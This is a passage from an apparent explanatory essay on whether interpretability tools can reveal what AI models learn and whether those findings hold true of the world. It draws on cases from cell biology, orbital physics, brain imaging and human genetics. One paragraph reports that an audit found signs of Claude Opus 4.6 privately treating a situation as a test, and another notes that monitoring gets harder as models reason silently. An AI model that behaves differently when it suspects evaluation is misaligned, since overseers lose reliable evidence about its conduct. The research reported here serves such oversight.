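In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The single-token features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. Using only the averaged features, it picked the right message from ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% using single-token features, so the shorter description had lost some detail.

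### How good the dictionaries are

Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model, so researchers usually judge a dictionary by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activity, and a perfect copy scores 1. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this measure on artificial activity, which consisted of lists of 100 numbers built from 3,200 known features. On average, 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all very common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

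They also trained dictionaries on real language models. Those whose directions had to stay close to randomly chosen directions, or whose other parts were random, scored almost as well as ordinary dictionaries.

| Test | Handicapped | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
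| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The most successful handicapped dictionaries were only partly random. Each direction could move away from its random starting direction until the overlap between the two fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room for learning. The result is still a serious problem for the tests, because a dictionary can pass them without having found the features the model uses.

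A high explained variance can also result from copying one dominant pattern. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 99.9% of the variance in some models lies along a single direction. A dictionary that copied this direction perfectly but missed a third of the variance outside it would still score about 99.97%. They found one that scored 99.96% and left 33% of that outside variance unexplained.

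The dominant direction also made dictionaries unstable. When Delisle and Tan trained a second dictionary on the same model, an average of 47 of the first dictionary's 50 most important features had no match in it, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Breiman's neural networks similarly reached equal accuracy in different ways, but much of the disagreement between the dictionaries had a simple fix. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.

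### The return to single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the second network may be unnecessary. Cammarata attributes the muddled neurons of early image networks to design problems and weak tools rather than to superposition. A neuron may only appear to respond to unrelated things. One began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

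Neurons have a positive and a negative side. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these sides have one main job and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In results published in 2023 by an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the new estimate comes from preliminary checks and depends on how broadly one defines a job.

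Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with experiments on a larger Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in most of each layer, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, so a vague description such as "sport" could pass the test without distinguishing tennis from football. In a stricter test, they replaced a neuron's strong activity with a simulation based on its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

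Shone and Dunlap (2026) supported part of this case in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, where they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds the name "John" when a text concerns either John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes a compromise in which something like superposition compresses the running list that layers share, but not the neurons.

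Even if people could understand every neuron, reading a model would still take a long time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Reading 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take more than two working years at a minute each. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

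### Several circuits for one behaviour

A short, readable circuit might still be only one of many possible explanations of a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to examine every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could calculate XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

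To distinguish a network's real mechanism from a plausible story, researchers replace some of its internal activity with activity from a run on different inputs. They then check whether the output changes as the proposed procedure implies. Méloux and colleagues tried only two procedures on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly. Each also passed in several places within the network. Several parts of the network could calculate XOR on their own, and each part had more than one valid interpretation.

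*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports similar results in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so the findings may not be limited to tiny networks. It compares these results with biology, where different structures can perform the same function. If the comparison holds, a researcher could describe a function correctly while disagreeing with a colleague about which parts perform it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that reasonable changes in the analysis led to different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

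The result can also depend on how researchers switch neurons off. They can set a neuron to zero or give it the value it had on some other text. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), these two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. The paper also found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Researchers could therefore report several circuits and how they tested each one, much as statisticians report a whole Rashomon set.

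### Predicting behaviour on new data

An explanation that is not unique could still be useful if it predicts what a model will do in new situations. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Every training example fitted two possible rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring them to nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on such examples. The paper then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but do not nest.

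In some networks, certain attention heads, the parts that determine how much weight to give each earlier token, tracked where the nesting went wrong. Li and colleagues could identify these heads using only the ordinary examples. Networks that had them usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But switching the heads off showed that some of them worked against the rule, so a head could be good evidence that a network would apply the rule without causing it to do so.

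A few networks followed a third rule on the new strings, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. This rule would accept half of the incorrect training strings, so the networks must have suppressed it on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect it was left over from early training. A test of which parts mattered on ordinary strings could easily have missed it. More generally, switching off a head had only weakly related effects on ordinary and new strings.

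These were toy tasks, though the link between nested attention patterns and nested rules also appeared in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. The results suggest that a faithful account of how a model behaved with past patients might not describe how it will behave with an unusual one.

### More modest aims

By the end of 2026, two of the leading interpretability teams had moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular AI safety problems and checking progress by experiment. Nanda had earlier helped explain the addition network in full.

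Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their text less useful for monitoring them, and partly because models have behaved badly in real incidents and investigators need to know why. The team is still trying to understand models, and the update describes new research on them at different levels of abstraction.

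Some newer tools produce words instead of numbered features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed signs that the model was treating a situation as a test without mentioning it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

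Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Single neurons can also be useful without a complete account of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, although neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also used neurons to help show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

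Researchers could use the same approach on a network trained on the health study. They might start with the patients whose predicted risk of diabetes seems most surprising, find the few dozen internal features that most affect those predictions, and switch each one off. This would take days instead of centuries. The results could show that the network relies on a feature resembling kidney function, but researchers would still need evidence from patients to learn whether kidney function affects diabetes.

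## Tests of extracted patterns against the world

A few teams have tested the patterns they found inside a network by experimenting on cells or people, and others have compared them with the results of earlier experiments.

### Microscope AI

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which describes an idea called "microscope AI". Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. In his proposal, people would train a model to predict a large body of data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and then decide for themselves what to do. Google Translate is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because people use its output. A microscope version would instead show people everything the network had learned about the two languages it translates between.

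Olah liked the idea because a microscope takes no actions, which makes it safer than an agent. But he doubted that it could compete with agents, and he expected more from other uses of interpretability. He thought that a complete, readable version of a network might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. He also guessed that the concepts inside models would become clearer as models approached human ability and alien to people beyond that point, which would make a microscope hardest to use on the models people could learn the most from.

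A model used as a microscope would clearly succeed if people read a previously unknown pattern from it and an intervention in the world then confirmed that pattern. Most published results meet only part of this standard. Researchers often look for known patterns because that is the easiest way to check a method. They also often confirm a pattern by finding the same correlation in new data, which does not rule out a confounder.

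### What two models of cells contain

Biologists can measure how active thousands of genes are in a single cell. Geneformer was trained on such measurements from about 30 million cells, and scGPT on measurements from about 33 million. Both are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, asked whether the two models had learned which genes control which.

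Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into features, on every layer of both models. This gave 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and checked whether they overlapped with known gene groups in five biological databases. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one group. One feature responded to genes that are active when a cell divides, such as CDK1 and CDC20.

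The features also formed clusters whose members tended to be active together. Geneformer had only 6 to 12 clusters per layer, with recognisable themes such as metabolism or immune signalling. A biologist could read through these in minutes, so the length of the output was not the main obstacle here.

To check whether Geneformer used the features, Kendiukhov switched off 50 of the best-described ones, one at a time. The model's predictions changed more for the genes that matched a feature's description than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36 and, for one feature, a factor of 114.5. The same test on scGPT found no such difference, but it was weaker because Kendiukhov had not saved the real gene activity and had to give every gene the same value.

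The most important test used data from real cells in which experimenters had silenced one gene at a time. The silenced genes included 48 that code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on the altered cells and looked for features whose activity had changed. If the model had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, silencing that factor should mostly affect features for its known target genes.

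| Test | Where the change was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature in Geneformer | In the model | Matching genes affected 2.36 times as much as others |
| Switch off a feature in scGPT | In the model | Matching genes affected 0.98 times as much as others |
| Silence a transcription factor, then run Geneformer | In the cell | Expected features responded for 3 of 48 factors |

Of 100 silenced genes (including the 48), 92 changed at least one of Geneformer's features, but the features that changed were rarely the right ones. Kendiukhov then trained new dictionaries on a mixture of blood cancer, immune, kidney and lung cells, in case the original cells had been too uniform. The number of successes rose from 3 to 5, but none of the original 3 was among the 5, so the improvement may well have been luck.

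These results show how a person could understand the model without understanding the cell. When a cell divides, many genes become active together. A feature for cell division helps a model predict some of these genes from the others, and switching it off worsens only those predictions. An explanation based on this feature would be faithful to the model, but the model can make these predictions without any information about which gene switches on the rest.

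The gene-silencing test may have been too harsh. The database of known targets is far from complete, so a correct response could count as a failure, and there were only 20 cells for each silenced gene. A different kind of dictionary might also find more. But the result was 3 of 48, or about 6%, and Kendiukhov had set the target for success at 30%.

### Orbits without gravity

Nobody has a complete list of what each gene controls, but physicists know what keeps planets in orbit. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this knowledge to test a network with 109 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

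Kepler's laws describe orbits as ellipses and predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's laws do not explain.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. This should have been easy if the network already represented gravity, but the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. With a comparison model that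 received the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games usually proposed legal moves. When the researchers retrained them to report the position of the pieces, the networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The networks had learned roughly as much of the position as they needed for their task.

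Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to a design choice by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting representation. Neighbouring bins therefore started out as unrelated as any others, and training never brought them fully together. Without a good representation of space, the network could not reliably calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

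Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, the shape of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, while with only 2, the gravitational force could be read almost perfectly instead. Two recent positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, so the network only has to calculate how gravity will change its motion.

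The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions because it could average out errors over many positions. A developer who chose the more accurate model would therefore have chosen Kepler's description over Newton's. But after an intervention, such as a rocket pushing a planet into a new orbit, a network that extends the old ellipse would probably predict the wrong positions, while one that calculates forces would need only two new positions to predict the rest.

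Liu and colleagues' result is encouraging, but they knew in advance that Newton's law needs two positions and that they should look for force. They acknowledge that their method cannot find a law that people haven't thought of. Nobody analysing the health study would have such knowledge to guide the design of a network.

### Predicting the results of new experiments

A model that has learned causes should be able to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Biologists have tested this with interventions on cells, which they call perturbations, and compared complicated models with very simple rules.

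*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. It used data from an experiment in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs. They were compared with a simple rule that adds the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If raising gene A doubles the activity of gene C, and raising gene B triples it, the rule predicts that raising both will multiply it by six. Every model made substantially larger errors than this rule.

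Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also looked at pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. The simple rule can never predict these differences, so a better model should be most useful for these pairs. None of the models identified these pairs better than a rule that predicts no change from an untreated cell.

The simplest way to predict the effect of altering a single gene that was not altered in the training data was to use the average result of all the other experiments. No deep learning model consistently beat this rule. It works well partly because many genes tend to respond in much the same way whatever an experimenter does to the cell, as *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations* (2026) explains. *Systema* also found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten data sets.

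A linear model first trained on gene-silencing experiments in a different cell type consistently beat the other approaches. Pretraining on large collections of untouched cells helped only a little. A few thousand interventions were apparently more useful than millions of observations for predicting the effects of other interventions.

By late 2026, results were more mixed but not very different. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets, using 24 measures of success. On most data sets, the predicted and actual activity of genes had a correlation above 0.95. This is weak evidence that the methods can predict the effects of perturbations, because most perturbations change a cell very little. Someone who predicted that every city would have the same population next year as this year would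 also get a very high correlation.

The methods looked less impressive when Li and colleagues scored only the changes. One method, PerturbNet, was better than the others at identifying which genes changed, but foundation models tended to predict changes that were too similar to one another. No method worked consistently on a new type of cell. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that a simple linear model still beat every deep model tested on a large set of gene-silencing experiments. The paper also reports an attempt to predict the effect of silencing a new gene from the most similar genes in the training data. When a model chose the similar genes, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.21 with the real ones. With a perfect choice, the correlation would have been 0.59, so the training data contained useful information that the model missed.

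Competitions have produced similar results. More than 1,200 teams entered a 2025 contest to predict the effects of silencing genes in human stem cells. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines on every measure, and that the winners combined deep learning with traditional statistics. According to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), a type of regression first described in 1970 finished 15th. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task, in which teams had to predict results in six cell types without seeing any experiments on those cells.

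Some researchers think these comparisons are too pessimistic, because foundation models do better on certain measures. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. Even so, anyone searching one of these models for the causes of gene activity would be examining a system that often predicts the effects of interventions no better than an average does.

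### Explanations tested in a brain scanner

*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a study of language and the brain, reports much better results. The researchers scanned three people while they listened to 20 hours of stories. The scanner divided the brain into small cubes called voxels and measured the blood flow in each, which rises when the brain cells there are more active. The researchers then ran the same stories through large language models and used the models' internal activity to predict each voxel's response. The predictions were good, but they came from long lists of numbers that nobody could interpret.

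The researchers turned these predictions into explanations that they could test:

1. Give the predictive model a large catalogue of phrases of one to three words, and find those with the highest predicted response in a voxel.
2. Have a language model summarise the phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation".
3. Have it write new sentences about food preparation, and check that the predicted response is high for these too.
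4. Have it write a story with one paragraph for each voxel's explanation, and put the same people back in the scanner to read it.

The third step tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model, and the fourth tests whether it is true of the brain. In the fourth, 41 of 51 voxels responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others. Only about half would have done so if the explanations had been useless. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, while the researchers could expect at most 0.4 to 0.7 from a typical voxel. So the explanations were mostly right but left a good deal out.

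This confirmation was experimental, because the researchers chose what people read and measured what changed. But, as is usual in experiments with text, a paragraph about preparing food also mentions kitchens, hands and knives, and any of these might affect the voxel instead. Antonello and colleagues accept that an explanation can be correct without being the only thing that activates a voxel.

They also tried to tell apart three brain regions that all respond to places. Stories written for one region had activated the others as well, so they looked for explanations that would activate only one of the three. This worked for two regions. One responded especially to the names of places and the other, oddly, to unappetising food. The story for the third region activated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* overstates this result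 when it says that the method "teased the three apart".

Finally, the researchers searched the front of the brain in two people for small areas that nobody had described. They started with 1,117 candidate areas, kept 201 whose explanations were stable, and wrote stories on the four most common themes. Activity rose significantly in 68 areas. Different areas responded to dialogue, clock times, measurements such as "fifty feet", and descriptions of one person noticing another.

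The findings about these small areas come close to the standard for a successful microscope, because the patterns came from a model, they were new, and an intervention confirmed them. The patterns still need testing in more than two people. An area's response to clock times also doesn't show what the area contributes to understanding them. Finding that out would require intervening on the brain itself.

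### An algorithm from inside scGPT

In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) extracted a useful pattern directly from scGPT's internal parameters. Blood cells develop from stem cells along several branches that lead to red cells, T cells and other types. An AI system tested dozens of ideas about what scGPT might represent. The first idea to pass all of its tests was that the model arranges blood cells according to how they develop.

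Kendiukhov copied the relevant parameters out of scGPT and trained a small program to convert their output into a ten-dimensional map. The map places cells close together if few developmental steps separate them. The result works without the rest of scGPT, and a compressed version takes up less than a megabyte. About two thirds of what it does depends on four groups of genes, each corresponding to a known family of blood cells.

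Kendiukhov then compared the program with established methods on cells from donors it had not seen. It was the best at arranging cells in order of development. Ignoring whether the order ran forwards or backwards, its correlation with the accepted order was 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the best established method. It was also better than the other methods at distinguishing two kinds of T cell. But some established methods were better at assigning cells to exact stages, and the approach failed on a small set of lung cells.

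The confirmation was correlational, since nobody altered a cell to see whether it would develop differently. Biologists also already knew the order in which blood cells develop, and Kendiukhov used that knowledge to train the map. Still, the study shows that a small, fairly readable part of an opaque model can be useful without the rest, even though the same model may contain little about what controls what.

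*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) also recovered known patterns. Beattie and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on a network that analyses images, then ranked the features by how well each one separated two subspecies of butterfly that look almost alike. Features near the top corresponded to the wing markings that experts use to tell the subspecies apart. With such a ranking, a biologist would have to look at only a few features out of thousands. The paper presents this as a test of the method and leaves the search for unknown traits to future work.

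### Antibiotics and Alzheimer's disease

In a 2023 search for new antibiotics, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 39,312 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that often resists treatment. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to predict which of about 12 million other compounds would kill the bacterium without harming human cells.

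The researchers also looked for the part of each molecule responsible for its predicted effect. A search program removed atoms and bonds from a promising compound for as long as that effect stayed high, leaving a small core that the networks predicted was enough to kill bacteria. Many compounds shared the same core, so chemists could consider a few families of molecules instead of a long list of separate compounds.

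Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those built around the predicted cores were more likely to work as antibiotics, and one family also reduced resistant infections in mice. These experiments confirmed a new pattern. The explanation identified which part of the molecule mattered but not why, and nobody could have learned the reason from the networks. Further laboratory work suggested that the compounds kill bacteria by disrupting the electrical and chemical gradient across their membranes.

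The antibiotic and brain studies both found out what a model had learned by giving it many inputs and recording its predictions, without examining individual features inside the network. Each explanation named something that researchers could change, either the text of a story or the structure of a molecule, and the experiments were cheap enough to run dozens or hundreds of times. The antibiotic networks had also learned from interventions, because researchers had tested each of the 39,312 compounds on bacteria.

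Biomarkers, measurements that indicate a disease, are easier to find because they don't have to be causes. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported one for Alzheimer's disease. They examined a model trained on DNA fragments circulating in the blood and found that it detected the disease largely from their lengths. A simple classifier based on fragment length also worked in a separate group of people.

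That confirmation was correlational, which is the right kind of evidence for a blood test, because the test only has to identify people who have the disease. Correlational evidence does not show that changing the fragments would help anyone. The disease itself, or a drug many patients take, might change the fragments.

### Building mechanisms into training

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, draw a pessimistic conclusion from results like those on orbits and gene regulation. They argue that because ordinary training rewards only prediction, a model may never represent the mechanisms that produce the data, and then no method of interpretation could find them. They consider this a bigger problem than the difficulty of interpreting models. Oh and Jin argue that a faithful explanation cannot by itself show how the world works. Posner and colleagues go further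 and doubt that many of these models contain much worth finding.

Their remedy is to train a different kind of model, which they call a Mechanistic World Model. It would have three parts:

- **Variables** describe the state of a system. Each has a type, such as a mass or a distance, which the model learns for itself.
- **Mechanisms** are reusable rules. Each is a pair (Σ, f), where Σ lists the types of variable that go in and come out, and f calculates one from the other.
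- **Structure** records which variables each mechanism applies to in a particular system.

Gravity would be one mechanism. Its Σ would specify two masses and a distance as inputs and a force as the output, and its f would be Newton's formula. The model could apply it to the Sun and the Earth and again to the Earth and the Moon without learning anything new. Training would reward the model for using few mechanisms and for combining existing ones before inventing others. The model would also propose the experiments that would best distinguish between competing explanations.

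If the same mechanisms recur throughout a system, a model built from them would be much easier to read than a list of a million pairs. A person could learn fifty mechanisms that each apply in thousands of places. But some biological systems may have few reusable parts, and a model penalized for complexity might then leave out real causes.

Posner and colleagues' proposal is a blueprint, and they say it is an open question whether larger predictive models would acquire the same abilities without it. They also acknowledge that existing methods for learning causal variables have worked mainly on artificial data. Liu and colleagues' networks provide some support, since a simple restriction led them to learn forces instead of ellipses. However, people who already knew the answer chose that restriction.

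Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, describe how to test whether building known biochemical rules into a model of a cell improves its predictions. Researchers would build two models that differ only in whether they must obey those rules, then compare how well they predict the effects of new drugs or genetic changes. If the rules didn't help, there would be little reason to accept the extra difficulty of including them.

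Kendiukhov's less drastic suggestion is to include the results of interventions in a model's original training. The linear model that learned from gene-silencing experiments is some evidence for this approach. The brain and antibiotic studies also suggest that Posner and colleagues may be asking for too much, because ordinary predictive models supplied good hypotheses, though somebody still had to test them.

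Neither approach would be enough on its own for the health study. The study's records contain no experiments to train on, and a preference for simple mechanisms cannot show whether a blood protein causes diabetes or whether obesity causes both.

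## The record of human genetics

Geneticists have faced a similar problem for about twenty years. They test millions of DNA variants for correlation with traits such as height or diabetes, and find far more correlations than anyone could investigate one at a time. They have also had the time and money to find out what some of these correlations mean.

### Testing the whole genome

Human DNA is about 3 billion letters long, and everyone has two copies, one from each parent. A variant is a position where people differ, for example where some have an A and others a G. A genome-wide association study looks for variants that correlate with a trait:

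1. Read each participant's DNA at several hundred thousand positions, and infer the letters at many others from reference genomes.
2. For every variant, count each person's copies of one version, such as the G. The count is 0, 1 or 2.
3. Estimate how much the trait changes with each extra copy, adjusting for age, sex and ancestry.
4. Select the variants with a p-value below 5 in 100 million.

The threshold is a Bonferroni correction, 0.05 divided by one million tests. There are about ten million common variants, but neighbouring ones are strongly correlated, so geneticists in the 2000s estimated that testing them all in people of European ancestry was equivalent to about one million independent tests.

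Neighbouring variants correlate because people inherit DNA in long stretches. Each chromosome a parent passes on is a patchwork of that parent's two copies, usually with only a few joins. A join falls between two variants 10,000 letters apart only about once in 10,000 transmissions, so the two usually stay together for thousands of generations. If one of them makes people taller, the other will also correlate with height, even if it has no effect.

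Differences in ancestry can also make a variant look like a cause when it isn't. If a variant is more common in the Netherlands than in Italy, it will correlate with height in a mixed sample even if the Dutch are taller only because of their diet. Researchers adjust for this using broad patterns across the genome that reflect where people's ancestors lived.

### Twelve thousand signals for height

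Height is a convenient test case because it is easy to measure and strongly inherited. Its heritability, the share of variation between people due to genetic inheritance, is about 80%. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three genome-wide studies of height included more than 50,000 people but found only 54 genomic regions linked to height, which explained about 5% of the variation.

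*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and tested 1,385,132 variants. About 250,000 of them (18%) passed the threshold. Most of these added no information once the researchers accounted for nearby variants, which left 12,111 nearly independent signals. The table shows how the number of signals grew with sample size.

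| Participants | Independent signals | Share of the genome close to a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 696,000 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 2.5 million | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 5.3 million | 12,111 | 21% |

In a study of 5.3 million people, a variant can pass the threshold while explaining only about 0.0006% of the variation in height. Together, the 12,111 signals explain 40% of that variation among people of European ancestry, and the regions around them account for nearly all the influence of common variants on height.

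The same broad groups of related genes stood out at every sample size, and Yengo and colleagues conclude that about 250,000 people were enough to identify them. Adding another 5 million people produced thousands more signals but hardly changed these groups.

Two other results help show how much of this is causal. The signals explained about 33% of the variation in height between siblings. Ancestry cannot account for this, because siblings have the same ancestors and chance determines which versions of the variants each inherits. But the signals explained only about 10% of the variation among people of African ancestry. Up to 84% of that loss of accuracy may result from differences between populations in how common the variants are and how strongly they correlate with nearby variants. Many of the 12,111 signals probably only correlate with nearby causes, and a correlation that holds in one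 population can fail in another.

Much of the remaining heritability seems to come from rarer variants. *Increased burden of ultra-rare structural variants* describes an early analysis of complete genomes by Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues, which brought the heritability estimate for height close to the estimate from twins. In a larger analysis of 34 traits in about 347,000 people, which Wainschtein and colleagues published in 2025, the variants in complete genomes accounted for an average of about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) cautions that more sequencing does not remove the methodological problems. For example, estimates from twins assume that identical twins' environments are no more similar than those of other twins.

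### Fine-mapping

Fine-mapping estimates which variant in a region is responsible for a signal. Suppose five neighbouring variants pass the threshold, exactly one of them affects the trait, and all five were equally likely to be that variant before anyone saw the data. Let z be a variant's estimated effect divided by its standard error. In a large sample, if the variants are about equally common, the weight of evidence for each is roughly proportional to e^(z²/2). Dividing each weight by the sum of all five gives the probability that the variant is causal.

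| Variant | z | Weight relative to A | Probability of being causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 1 | 60% |
| B | 6.9 | 0.50 | 30% |
| C | 6.7 | 0.13 | 8% |
| D | 6.5 | 0.03 | 2% |
| E | 6.0 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

A 95% credible set is the smallest group of variants whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Here it contains A, B and C. With four times as many people and the same estimated effects, every z would double and A's probability would rise to 94%. A larger sample does not reduce doubt about causes in the health study, but it does here because the rival explanations are a few neighbouring variants, all of them measured. Even so, no sample would be large enough to separate A and B if they always occurred together.

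Real probabilities vary a lot. For ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* reports a probability of 75% for a variant linked to the gene ERAP1, 89% for one linked to IL23R, and 100% for one linked to B3GNT2.

These figures assume that researchers measured the true cause and that each region contains only one. If they didn't measure it, the calculation divides its probability among neighbouring variants. A region can also contain several causes. Near ACAN, a gene involved in skeletal growth, Yengo and colleagues found 25 separate signals within 100,000 letters of DNA. Newer methods allow for several causes but need accurate information about how the variants correlate.

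Even a probability of 100% doesn't identify the gene through which the variant acts. More than 90% of disease-associated variants lie outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins, according to *Mapping the functional impact of non-coding regulatory elements in primary T cells*. Many of these variants probably affect how active a gene is, and that gene isn't necessarily the nearest one.

### Inherited variants as natural experiments

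Mendelian randomisation uses genetic variants to test whether one trait affects another. *Inferring causal networks for genomic trios with high-dimensional confounding variables* explains the principle. If nature assigns people's variants more or less at random, a population resembles a randomised experiment. Any causal effect between a variant and a trait must also run from the variant to the trait, because a trait cannot change the DNA someone inherited.

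This could help with the blood protein that correlates with diabetes in the health study. Suppose a certain variant raises the protein. If the protein causes diabetes, people with the variant should have more diabetes. If early diabetes raises the protein instead, the variant should have no correlation with diabetes. The size of the effect is:

effect of the protein on diabetes = effect of the variant on diabetes ÷ effect of the variant on the protein

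For diseases, researchers do this division with the logarithms of odds. If each copy of the variant raises the protein by half a standard deviation and multiplies the odds of diabetes by 1.05, a full standard deviation multiplies them by 1.05², or about 1.10.

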